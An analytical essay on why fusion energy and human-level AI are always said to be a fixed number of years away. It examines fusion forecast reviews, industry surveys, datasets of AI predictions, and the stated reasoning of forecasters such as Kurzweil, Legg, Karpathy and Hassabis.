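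Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking", and that progress is accelerating. But the forecast arrival date moved 19 years later in the first decade and almost ten years later in the second, when the horizon hardly changed, as in the joke. In the third decade, from 2012 to 2022, the date didn't move. A forecaster who learned nothing new in those ten years would have kept the same date and so cut her horizon by ten years. The apparent acceleration is therefore what one would see if forecasters had simply stopped postponing the date. That is an improvement on the previous decades, but it isn't evidence that anyone expected fusion to arrive earlier than they had before.

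The curve's 1992 figure is very weak, because only one of the 23 values for a demonstration plant dates from before 2000, a 1989 text in which fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away". The later figures are better supported. Plain averages of the listed values are 28.5 years for 2000–2006 (six values), 29.3 for 2010–2012 (three) and 18.8 for 2020–2022 (eleven), which put arrival in about 2033, 2041 and 2040. So the date receded and then held still even without a fitted curve. The curve shouldn't be extended past 2022, because it would reach a horizon of zero in 2031, nine years before the arrival date implied by its 2022 value.

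The article also fits straight lines and interprets their downward slope as a sign of progress. According to its table, the horizon fell by 0.25 years per year for a demonstration plant and by 0.43 for a commercial one. (One sentence in the text swaps the two figures, but the next has them right.) Neither slope is statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.21 and 0.17, whereas the curved fits have p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. The slopes should be compared with −1 as well as 0, because a field that always says "30 years", like Ben, would have a slope of 0, and a field with a fixed date, like Anna, would have a slope of −1. The published fit implies a 95% interval of about −0.66 to +0.15 for the demonstration plant. Taken at face value, this interval is consistent with a constant horizon but not with a date that stayed fixed for the whole period.

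Another problem is that about a dozen of the 45 texts only retell the old joke, as in a 2009 article on fusion always being 50 years away, "as the old joke goes". A search for "always years" was bound to find these. Takeda and colleagues defend counting them by arguing that an author can choose between the 30-, 40- and 50-year versions, and presumably picks the one that feels right. That may be partly true, but a person retelling a joke is mostly repeating what others said. The retellings make up eleven of the 26 values for commercial plants and only one of the values for demonstration plants. They therefore have little effect on the headline figures, but they do affect the commercial curve, which peaks at 53 years in 2001.

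Nearly all the values are round. Those that aren't multiples of five, such as 18, 31, 38 and 47, all come from texts that named a calendar date or a decade, which the reviewers converted to a number of years. Authors who gave a number of years from now wrote 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 or 60. Because the values cluster so heavily on round numbers, the decimal in "17.8 years" comes only from the arithmetic.

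Some authors appear twice, so their forecasts can be compared over time. McCracken and Stott's book *Fusion: The Energy of the Universe* predicted electricity on the grid "within 30 years" in 2005 and again in its 2012 edition, so the implied date slipped from 2035 to 2042. They may not have revised the sentence. Gerald Kulcinski, by contrast, kept roughly the same date. He wrote in 1998 that a commercially acceptable product was at least 50 years away, and in 2003 that estimates had moved out to the middle of the century. His articles promoted other uses of fusion, such as making radioisotopes, and a distant date for electricity helped that case. Two examples can't show whether forecasters more often repeat a horizon or keep a date, but they show that an average horizon that stays flat over time may hide both habits.

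### The physics, the plant and the money

Fusion seems hard to reconcile with the pathway reading. Scientists understood the basic reaction before anyone gave a horizon, and hydrogen bombs had already released energy from it. According to the IAEA, after the invention of the tokamak, a standard measure of how well a machine heats and holds its fuel doubled every 1.8 years, a rate that gives a more than two thousandfold improvement in 20 years. Yet the official American horizon rose from 22 years in 1976 to 35 in 1990. If people could see more and more of the path, their horizons should have shrunk.

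A defender of the pathway reading can reply that the route that counts is the one people saw at the time. Bhabha could imagine a short path in 1955 because hardly anyone had yet tried to follow it. Experiments then showed how unstable a hot plasma is, and later work revealed problems with materials and fuel supply. Such findings lower confidence. I think the reply is fair, but it makes the pathway reading harder to test, because a longer horizon can always be attributed to newly discovered obstacles. It also leaves open what "a route is known" means for a machine that has to work physically, run reliably for decades and find a buyer.

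The experts who answered Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* in May 2026 disagreed about how much work remains. Their answers are easier to compare if the physics, the power plant and the money are considered separately.

The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser laboratory in California, has achieved the physics result Cockcroft was waiting for. In December 2022 it got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers put in, though running the lasers took far more energy than the pellet released. Tammy Ma, who works there, told Gizmodo that the facility had by then reached ignition ten times.

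Engineers are much further from a power plant. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory said that the facility fires one to three times a day, while a plant of this type would need about ten shots a second. That is roughly 300,000 times the facility's rate, even at three shots a day. She named materials as the biggest obstacle, because the parts have to survive the heat and radiation for years. Shutaro Takeda, the review's lead author, instead named making all the systems work together.

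Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion start-up, blamed funding. He said past optimism had assumed adequate and steady funding, and that many of his colleagues left for other fields during the lean years and never came back. If so, a funding cut slows the work and also forces the next team to relearn some of it. Dividing the remaining cost by the annual budget would therefore give too short a horizon.

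Ma was confident that people would get there, "whether it takes us a decade or five". She hardly doubts that fusion will work but is very unsure when, and a single horizon can't express both. On a pathway reading that considered only the physics, she should give a short horizon.

The timing of the changes also suggests that stated horizons didn't mainly reflect the physics. If they had, the 2022 result should have shortened them sharply. Company forecasts from before and after it are much alike, though most of the companies don't use lasers and had presumably counted on the physics already. Horizons for a demonstration plant had shortened earlier, during the 2010s, when private investors were arriving. But Takeda and colleagues note that expectations began to change before the private money came, and that the companies may have benefited from the optimism as much as they caused it.

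The age of the research alone doesn't explain the stated horizons either. Turchi recalled that the reactor was always as many years away as the research was old, which fits the official dates fairly well up to 1990. If the research began in about 1950, it was 26 years old when the 1976 plan gave a horizon of 22 years, and 40 years old when the advisory committee gave one of 35. By 2022 the research was over 70 years old, but the fitted horizon was 17.8 years.

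### The record to late 2026

Takeda told Gizmodo in May 2026 that scientists "now" believe fusion energy is only 17.8 years away, but that figure comes from the 2022 end of the curve. Counted from 2022, it gives an arrival date of 2040. Repeating it in 2026 moved the date to 2044, although nobody had made a new forecast. Some of the horizons that never shrink may have lasted because people kept quoting old figures as if they were current.

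Takeda also described a poll of 4,000 people in Japan about when fusion would first generate electricity. The most common answer, chosen by 1,074 people (27%), was "within 10 years", which Takeda called remarkable optimism. But unless a great many respondents had no opinion, the median answer was later than ten years. Takeda, who co-founded a fusion engineering company, worried that the public might come to expect fusion before the industry was ready.

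Fusion companies give their own forecasts in an annual survey by their trade body, the Fusion Industry Association. In July 2026 the association reported that 56 companies had raised a record $4.48 billion in 12 months (CleanTech Alliance, *The 2026 Global Fusion Industry Report*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 71% expected the first fusion plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) compares this with "over two-thirds" in 2021 and finds that confidence has grown.

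In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), 38 of 45 companies, or 84%, expected a plant to deliver electricity to the grid by 2040, a smaller share than the year before. With so few companies, half a dozen answers could account for the whole drop, and the membership changes from year to year. Over the five years since 2021, the decade in which companies expect grid electricity has not changed, so the horizon has shrunk by about five years, as it should if they have a particular date in mind.

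The 2025 survey also asked companies about their own prospects. Of the 41 that answered, 31 (76%) expected to deliver power to the grid by 2035, but only 24 of 45 (53%) expected *any* fusion plant in the world to have done so by then. Not every company answered both questions, so it is just possible that no company contradicted itself. More likely, several gave their business plan when asked about their own plant and a forecast when asked about everyone's. The gap gives some idea of how much more optimistic a plan can be than an estimate, even when the same people supply both.

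Those plans depend on money, as ERDA's did. The median company in 2025 said it needed about $700 million more to build its first plant. In the 2026 survey, companies named funding as the key short-term challenge, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). A company that has to raise such sums has an obvious reason to name an early date. Outside the industry, the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), updated in January 2026, disputes that recent breakthroughs could bring commercial fusion in the next 10 to 20 years.

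Two companies have set targets that can be checked soon. One is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. Its chief executive described SPARC in August 2026 as "about 80% complete", according to Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*. The trade outlet Enlit gives the company's targets as net fusion energy in 2027 and a grid-scale plant in the early 2030s. On the company's blog, Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, acknowledges that only one machine has produced net energy so far. If SPARC succeeds, it would be the second and would settle a question about physics, but it won't supply electricity, so the grid-scale target still depends on a plant that nobody has built.

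In 2023 Helion Energy agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant that it expected to have running by 2028. Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026) reported that the company was still aiming for 2028 when it raised that money in June 2026. Its horizon had shrunk from five years to two while the date stayed the same, as it would with a steady estimate of timing. But a date in a contract stays the same whatever the engineers privately expect, at least until it gets too close. In September, Neuhauser's *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) reported that the company was hedging on its timeline. A week later, Helion announced that the funding round had grown to $500 million (Stiffler, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, 2026).

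## Public predictions of human-level AI since 1950

People also tell the fusion joke about AI, usually with 20 years instead of 30. Nearly all the figures that seem to support it come from one dataset. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search for published predictions about AI since 1950. Their collection had 257 entries, including arguments such as "computers can't think because they don't have bodies". Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala were able to extract a date for human-level AI from 95 of them.

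### From statements to dates

Hardly any of the speakers had given both a year and the probability that human-level AI would arrive by then. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong lists the rules he used to turn each statement into a single "median" date. If the speaker gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if the speaker gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. He counted each survey as one prediction, using the median expert's date. When people had predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, he used their dates unchanged. He had to decide whether "within thirty years" meant a range, which would make the median 15 years, or a deadline, which would make it 30. The dataset includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by when he released the data.

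Armstrong set out to test the stereotype that people predict human-level AI will arrive in 20 to 30 years. In his first analysis, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), the peak came slightly earlier, with more than a third of the predictions 15 to 25 years ahead. There was a small rise at 50 years, and twelve predictions were more than 75 years ahead. For their paper, Armstrong and Sotala split the list into 62 predictions by experts and 33 by others. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 (39%) of the others. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that experts were better than other people at predicting when AI would come, and thought recent predictions might well contain the same errors as the old ones.

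The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it sounds. All 15 failed because human-level AI didn't arrive, so they are closer to one failure than to 15 independent ones. They are also among the 95 predictions, so Armstrong and Sotala were partly comparing the list with itself. Still, the failures show that people were predicting human-level AI in "20 years" long before 2012.

The list also leaves out the strongest doubters. In the early decades many people called AI impossible, so Armstrong had no date to record for them. He found no prediction from before the 1990s that put AI more than 50 years away, and thought that "in a century or two" had since partly replaced "impossible". The early predictions on the list therefore probably overstate how soon people then expected AI.

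### The expert column

Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column dividing experts from non-experts. She explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) that the column with 62 matching entries recorded how each speaker arrived at the prediction. Its eight options included causal models, philosophical arguments and "expert authority". The last apparently covered experts who offered only their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Experts who gave an argument were counted as non-experts.

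Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three other people were therefore in both groups. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Darrach's 1970 article in Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources, Minsky vehemently denied saying it.

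Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. The dataset therefore doesn't support the paper's most embarrassing result for experts, that they and amateurs make similar predictions. In the dataset, people who relied on expert authority did give horizons much like those of people who relied on something else, such as a model. Grace didn't find this surprising, because whether someone mentions a particular reason is fairly random. Kurzweil's predicted date, for example, hardly depends on whether he mentions computing trends.

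Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouping them by what the forecasters worked on. Here, "AGI researchers" are people trying specifically to build human-level AI, and "AI researchers" are the rest of the field.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
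| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". But the percentages fit groups of only about 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. By a standard test for small samples, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between AGI researchers and AI researchers about one time in six. If the gap is real, it could be because optimists are more likely to go into AGI research, or because people who work on AGI know something the rest of the field doesn't.

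### Predictions and lifespans

A more cynical theory, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people predict wonderful technologies for the last moment at which they could still benefit from them. Kevin Kelly of Wired named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives a third-hand account of its origin. Maes took people who had publicly predicted that humans would download their minds into computers, and plotted their predicted dates against the years in which they would turn 70. The two reportedly matched in every case. Kelly reported that nobody had kept the data.

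The law fails for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the speaker's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the speaker's expected death. An earlier count by Sotala, with one prediction per person, found six out of 37. Another seven put AI between 6 and 15 years before the speaker's expected death, so the predictions didn't peak near that date.

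The law also conflicts with the saying that people always predict AI in 20 years. If people predict AI for the end of their lives, a 30-year-old should say 50 years, and only people of about 60 should say 20. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and horizon (−0.017), though it suggests that the law might hold for mind downloading, which could save the speaker's life more directly than human-level AI would.

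### The cleaned list

AI Impacts also removed duplicates from the original list, along with survey results recorded as single predictions and entries that weren't about general AI. It kept repeated predictions by one person only if they were at least ten years apart, and added a few predictions that the search had missed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the resulting list of 65 entries.

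It also replaced Armstrong's single date with two. One is the earliest year by which the speaker implied AI was more likely than not, and the other is the latest year by which the speaker implied it was less likely than not. "AI in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "no AI by 2080" gives only the second. This avoids a problem with Armstrong's rules, which could date "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart. Under the new coding, the median dates are 2037 and 2033, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's.

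Later speakers did not give shorter horizons, as they should have if the field had been counting down to a fixed date. The correlation between the year of a statement and its horizon is 0.13, which is close to zero and positive, whereas a countdown would make it negative. One speaker's 2012 prediction of AI in the year 3012 could account for most of that small correlation, so comparing the full spread of horizons before and after 2000 is more reliable. For any number of years ahead, the share of speakers who expected AI within that time differs between the two periods by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The median predicted arrival date, meanwhile, moved from 2024 to 2042.

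So as a group the speakers behaved like Ben, who always says "20 years". But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period for a strong test. Still, the six oldest predictions all had horizons below the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance once in 64 times.

Few of the speakers appear often enough to follow individually, but the mathematician I. J. Good does. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, if one was built in the next century, which he thought likely. This forecast is better in form than most later ones because it gives a range and separates whether such a brain will be built from when. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and in 1970 he predicted about 1994, give or take ten years. His horizons were therefore 20, 16 and 24 years, all inside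 the famous range. His predicted date barely changed between 1959 and 1962, then moved 16 years later by 1970.

The speakers also knew one another. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the 65 dated from 1971 to 1992. In a forum discussion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, one person who knew the data had the impression that predictors very rarely cited each other and mostly made individual guesses. But people who read the same mailing list for years can end up with similar numbers without citing each other. MIRI's contractors might have found quite different predictions if they had moved in other circles, such as academic machine learning.

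### Public statements and survey answers

Public predictions come from people who chose to make them, unlike survey answers, which people give when asked. AI Impacts compared the two by matching each survey with public statements from similar kinds of people. The largest gap was 23 years, for a 2005 survey with a median of 2085. Among Kruel's interviewees, the AI researchers' median was 11 years later than that of comparable statements, and the AGI researchers' median was two years earlier. Three other surveys fell within the range of the matching statements. AI Impacts estimates that surveys typically give dates roughly a decade later than public statements do. The estimate is rough, partly because Kruel's interviews are in both sets.

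AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains why published predictions might favor earlier dates. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and an easier time finding a publisher. People who compile predictions can add to the bias. When Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, the original list recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and omitted Kapor's. Researchers had also apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The list included only the people who chose "within 70 years" and gave each a horizon of 70 years, a figure the researchers had picked.

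Published predictions can skew early even when every forecaster is honest. If ten authors write about life in 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. A reader who collects their predictions will get a median far earlier than the median for all ten.

### Why 20 years?

Some predictions would fall 16 to 25 years ahead even if nobody favored the number 20. If horizons followed a lognormal curve with a median of 30 years and the same spread as the hypothetical forecaster's curve in the earlier example, about 18% would fall in that range. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of 95 predictions (36%) did, so roughly half of the peak needs another explanation.

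Rounding could account for most of it. If everyone on that curve gave the nearest of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 years, as in the earlier example, about 30% would say "20". But many speakers named a calendar year, and a round year produces a round horizon only by coincidence. A commenter on Armstrong's first analysis redrew his graph by arrival date and thought the predictions fell into a few clusters, including one around 2000 for the early speakers and a small one at 2200. Another reader pointed out that these clusters may be imaginary, since the commenter had picked them out by eye from few data points. Still, 2030 was the median date on Armstrong's coding, and anyone who named it between 2005 and 2012 had a horizon of 18 to 25 years. A preference for the year 2030 would therefore look just like a preference for 20 years. To tell the two apart, the predictions would need to be spread evenly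 over many decades, which they aren't.

Armstrong's rules for coding statements could also have contributed to the peak. His midpoint rule turns "10 to 30 years" into 20, and does the same to "within 40 years" if he read it as a range. This is the only explanation that has been partly tested, because Armstrong repeated his count using AI Impacts' coding. In the recount, 36% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with about 30% under the smooth curve. The excess had shrunk from 18 percentage points to about six, which could be chance in a sample of 58. AI Impacts had also removed duplicates and surveys, so the coding rules may not explain the whole drop. Still, the peak depends a good deal on who prepared the list. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts' 2015 review, found only weak evidence of a tendency towards 20 years, and little evidence that a bias caused it.

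The best-known explanation for predictions of "20 years away" is that this horizon suits the forecaster. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that 20 years is near enough to get attention and may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the damage from a bold prediction that fails (quoted in Carrigan 2023, *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change*).

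If forecasters choose dates after their own careers end, their stated horizons should fall steeply with age, because a 35-year-old would have to say "more than 30 years" while a 60-year-old could say "ten". In the data, horizons hardly vary with age. Forecasters might have the average career in mind instead of their own, but then the theory predicts nothing about age. The claim that they choose a number that will interest people is harder to check. Public statements do give earlier dates than survey answers, as that claim implies, but they would also do so if optimists were more likely to speak publicly.

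*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), a set of discussion notes on the book, asks whether 20 years is the best choice for a self-interested forecaster. It is tempting to find a motive for whatever date people name. One participant compared AI forecasters with bank economists, who seldom look more than five years ahead. Several wrong forecasts rarely hurt an economist's career, because she can point to the ones that came true. By this reasoning, ambitious forecasters should make many short-term predictions rather than one safe long-term one.

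Bostrom's remark contains a fourth explanation, the pathway reading. He writes that most technologies that will matter in five or ten years are already in limited use, and that those that will reshape the world in less than fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes. Twenty years is long enough to suppose that a series of breakthroughs, "currently only vaguely imaginable", has happened by then. This is a more serious version of the xkcd table. Muehlhauser (2015) suggests a similar explanation in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*. To someone who sees no clear path, ten years feels like the earliest reasonable answer, and more than 50 feels overconfident unless she can name the obstacles that would take so long. She therefore picks a number in between, whatever the year. If forecasters do this, their predicted dates should move later as time passes. Muehlhauser thought the median forecast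 had moved later by about one year per calendar year, though he was judging by eye from a chart.

John McCarthy, another founder of AI, lacked a path to human-level AI but gave a wide range instead of saying "20 years". In 1977 he said that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. He called for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and guessed that it would take between five and 500 years. A listener learns far more about his state of knowledge from that range than from a round number, but Armstrong's midpoint rule would have reduced it to 252 years.

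The dataset can't show whether people say "20 years" because they have no route to human-level AI in mind (the pathway reading) or because they are rounding. Either way, horizons should cluster at 20 years and stay there as the decades pass. The column that Armstrong and Sotala mistook for expertise comes closest to a test. If the pathway reading is right, people who worked from a model or an argument should have given horizons in the range less often than people who gave only their intuition. They did so slightly more often, 39% against 34%. This is only weak evidence against the pathway reading, because the column combines models with restatements and unclear cases, and some people appear in both groups.

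Like the surveys, the public statements were about many different events. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, found that some speakers required AI to be conscious and others required it to write poetry. A peak at 20 years across such different events is hard to explain if each speaker estimated the date of a particular event, but easier to explain if they were giving a general impression of how far away AI felt. Grace looked for the reasoning behind the numbers, found little, and guessed that most were close to gut reactions.

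### Later collections

The original list stops in 2012, and stated horizons have changed since. A 2024 review by the think tank Convergence Analysis found that most recent median forecasts for AI on the scale of the industrial revolution were 10 to 40 years out, and that people were generally shortening theirs. The review advised some caution about the agreement between forecasts, because forecasters copy each other. It also mentioned Platt's law, an older version of the joke in which AI is always 30 years away.

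Later collections include repeated predictions by the same person, which the old list rarely did. According to Convergence Analysis, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio shortened his estimate from "decades to centuries" to 5–20 years, with 90% confidence. Geoffrey Hinton shortened his from 20–50 years to 20 or less. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029 and kept that date in 2024, so his horizon shrank from 30 years to five even though his prediction hadn't changed. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, so his horizon fell from about 52 years to under five in four years.

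By 2025 the stated horizons were much shorter. The forum writer jessicata, who collects AI predictions each year, found a large cluster of people expecting very large effects from AI by 2030, then five years away. The median date on Armstrong's 2012 list was also 2030, but the usual dates predicted between 2012 and 2025 were later, so the field had not been steadily counting down to 2030. Both the year 2030 and a horizon of five years are also round numbers.

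jessicata also checks old predictions when they fall due. Most of those about 2025 had overestimated AI, but people who make striking short-term predictions are usually people who expect a lot, as the post acknowledges. One of them had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. It didn't happen, and the prediction counted as false. A mark of "false" doesn't show whether a forecast was a year too early or decades out.

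The State of AI Report makes predictions for the coming year and grades them as hits, partial hits or misses. Forecasters who do this get the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala thought AI experts lacked, though this feedback teaches them little about 20-year horizons. Vague targets also remain a problem. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review that compares groups of forecasters, says the leaders of AI companies had the best view of the next generation of models but no clear definition of AGI.

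In March 2026, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) reported that current discussion of AGI dates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. An answer of "20 years" is therefore near the late end of the range today, whereas in 2012 it was the typical answer.

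## The reasons AI forecasters give for their horizons

Grace found little reasoning behind the old predictions, but several people who give AI horizons today have explained theirs at length in podcasts and essays. Their explanations of why they say ten years and not fifty are the most direct evidence of what the number stands for. This section covers six of these people. They aren't a representative sample of AI researchers, because reporters quote them for being famous or having striking views, and they mean different events by AGI. A speaker may also pick a number first and find reasons only when asked, so it helps to check whether the number changes when the reasons do.

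### Two dates from 1999

The inventor Ray Kurzweil first gave the date 2029 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and has kept it since. In the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says computers will pass the Turing test that year, and recalls that the prediction alarmed people at Stanford so much that they held an international conference. He reached the date by extending a trend in computing power. Because this kind of argument produces a calendar year, the horizon shrinks as time passes, and 2029 is now three years away.

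Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has also held roughly the same date since 1999, though he only worked out the details ten years later. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the expected year, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. He said he hadn't become more pessimistic. The expected year was later than the most likely one because of the probability he gave to the 2030s.

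Shane Legg's horizon in 2009 was 16 or 19 years, and on Armstrong and Sotala's list he would have looked like another person saying "20 years". Only his later statements show that he meant a date. At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged, and in 2023, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he still expected AGI around 2028. jessicata quotes him in 2025 saying that this "now means" a 50% chance within three years, so he was subtracting the elapsed years himself. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports the same odds for what he calls "minimal AGI". He had also put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50% in 2011, and the years that passed without it should by themselves have lowered that figure. For it to stay at 50%, he must have either seen encouraging evidence or adopted a less demanding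 definition.

A date is easier to keep for decades when the event is a little vague, and the definition of this event has become more exact over the years. According to The Decoder, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI, which also covers feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later. If the "roughly human-level" AI of 1999 meant full AGI, his date has slipped into the 2030s, but if it meant minimal AGI, the date has hardly moved.

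In 2009 Legg based his forecast partly on hardware. According to Al Fin's summary in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), he predicted that computers doing $10^{18}$ operations a second would be commonplace by 2020. Legg argued that more computing power makes the missing ideas easier to find, because researchers can search through more candidate programs and settle for a less efficient one. He had also learned a lot that year about how the brain works. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Is the brain a reasonable AGI design?*, he wrote that even a brief outline of what AGI designers should know would fill a 20-page paper.

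The hardware came late. No supercomputer reached that speed on the standard benchmark until 2022. In 2011 Legg had also predicted a "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic, mostly learned vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, perhaps the nearest thing to it, came out in 2022, about three years late. Legg kept the same date through both delays. Either progress elsewhere, perhaps in language models, made up for them, or his date never depended much on these reasons.

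His central estimate has also been steadier than the range around it. In a 2011 interview, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, barring a catastrophe. That December, he described his forecast as a lognormal curve with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. A list of predictions would record both forecasts as "2028", even though the second reaches 90% in about 2036 rather than 2050.

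Kurzweil and Legg don't fit the pathway reading well. In 1999 few researchers thought neural networks were the route to AGI, and both men kept their dates while that opinion reversed. If their horizons had depended on whether they could see a route, the number of years remaining should have stayed level for years and then dropped. However, people still quote these two partly because their dates haven't passed, whereas many dates in the lists of old predictions have.

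### "It just feels like a decade"

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI in its early years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that AI agents needed about ten more years of work. He was reacting to industry talk of a "year of agents", and he thought of an agent as something like an employee or an intern. He said present systems weren't intelligent enough for that, couldn't handle enough kinds of input or operate a computer well, and lacked continual learning, so they wouldn't remember what someone had told them.

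Patel saw the same gaps but had no idea whether continual learning would take 5, 10 or 50 years, so he asked Karpathy why he had chosen a decade. Karpathy said he was relying on intuition and about 15 years of hearing people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. He thought the problems were tractable but difficult, and said that when he averaged all this out, "it just feels like a decade to me".

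Karpathy's own words come very close to the pathway reading. "Tractable but difficult" describes the route, and the xkcd table's translation of "ten years" is much the same. Karpathy didn't give a duration for any of the missing abilities, so the decade can't be their sum. But his memory of earlier predictions is evidence about timing, even if he didn't calculate from it. He also said that the whole field had changed direction two or three times in his career, with surprising regularity. That is once every five to eight years, so a decade has room for one or two more changes. Someone who thought AGI needed about that many could use this to defend "ten years".

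One of his stories shows how unreliable a list of missing pieces can be. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks the project was far too early, because such an agent has to be built on a large language model, and none existed yet. A list of missing pieces written at that time would probably have left out large language models, the most important piece.

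His estimate also changed as others repeated it. Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy thought AGI was "at least a decade away", which rules out the seven years that "about a decade" would allow.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress, most of it after Karpathy's interview, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Karpathy, by contrast, thought the industry was predicting too much too soon. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself in March 2025. AI company leaders were mostly the only people who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. These were short-range forecasts, so the results don't refute a decade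 for AGI, but they suggest that an intuition formed by years of disappointed predictions could be too cautious.

### Hassabis and the missing originality

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as quoted in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). His answer had long been at least five to ten years, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about how his forecast changed in between. The table uses a 2025 quotation collected by jessicata and the 2026 sequence in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

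| Date of statement | Horizon | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| April 2026 | "very likely" within 5 years | by 2031 |
| June 2026 | 3 to 5 years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

In the four months from June to October, the middle of his range fell from four years to two and a half, so the arrival date moved about 14 months earlier. But someone who saw only his statements from 2025 and October 2026 would think he had been counting down to 2029 all along, as Anna does with 2045. With ranges this wide and so few statements, it is hard to tell whether a forecaster has changed his mind or is still counting down to the same date.

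Hassabis has explained what he thinks current AI lacks. In 2025, his forecast of "3–5 years" was for a system that could invent a scientific hypothesis as important as relativity. He has since proposed an "Einstein Test". As Kanchwala describes it, developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. 程 gives the cut-off as 1901 and says the system has to produce Einstein's discoveries of 1905. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that he still thinks AGI, unlike current models, will have to reason consistently and come up with original ideas.

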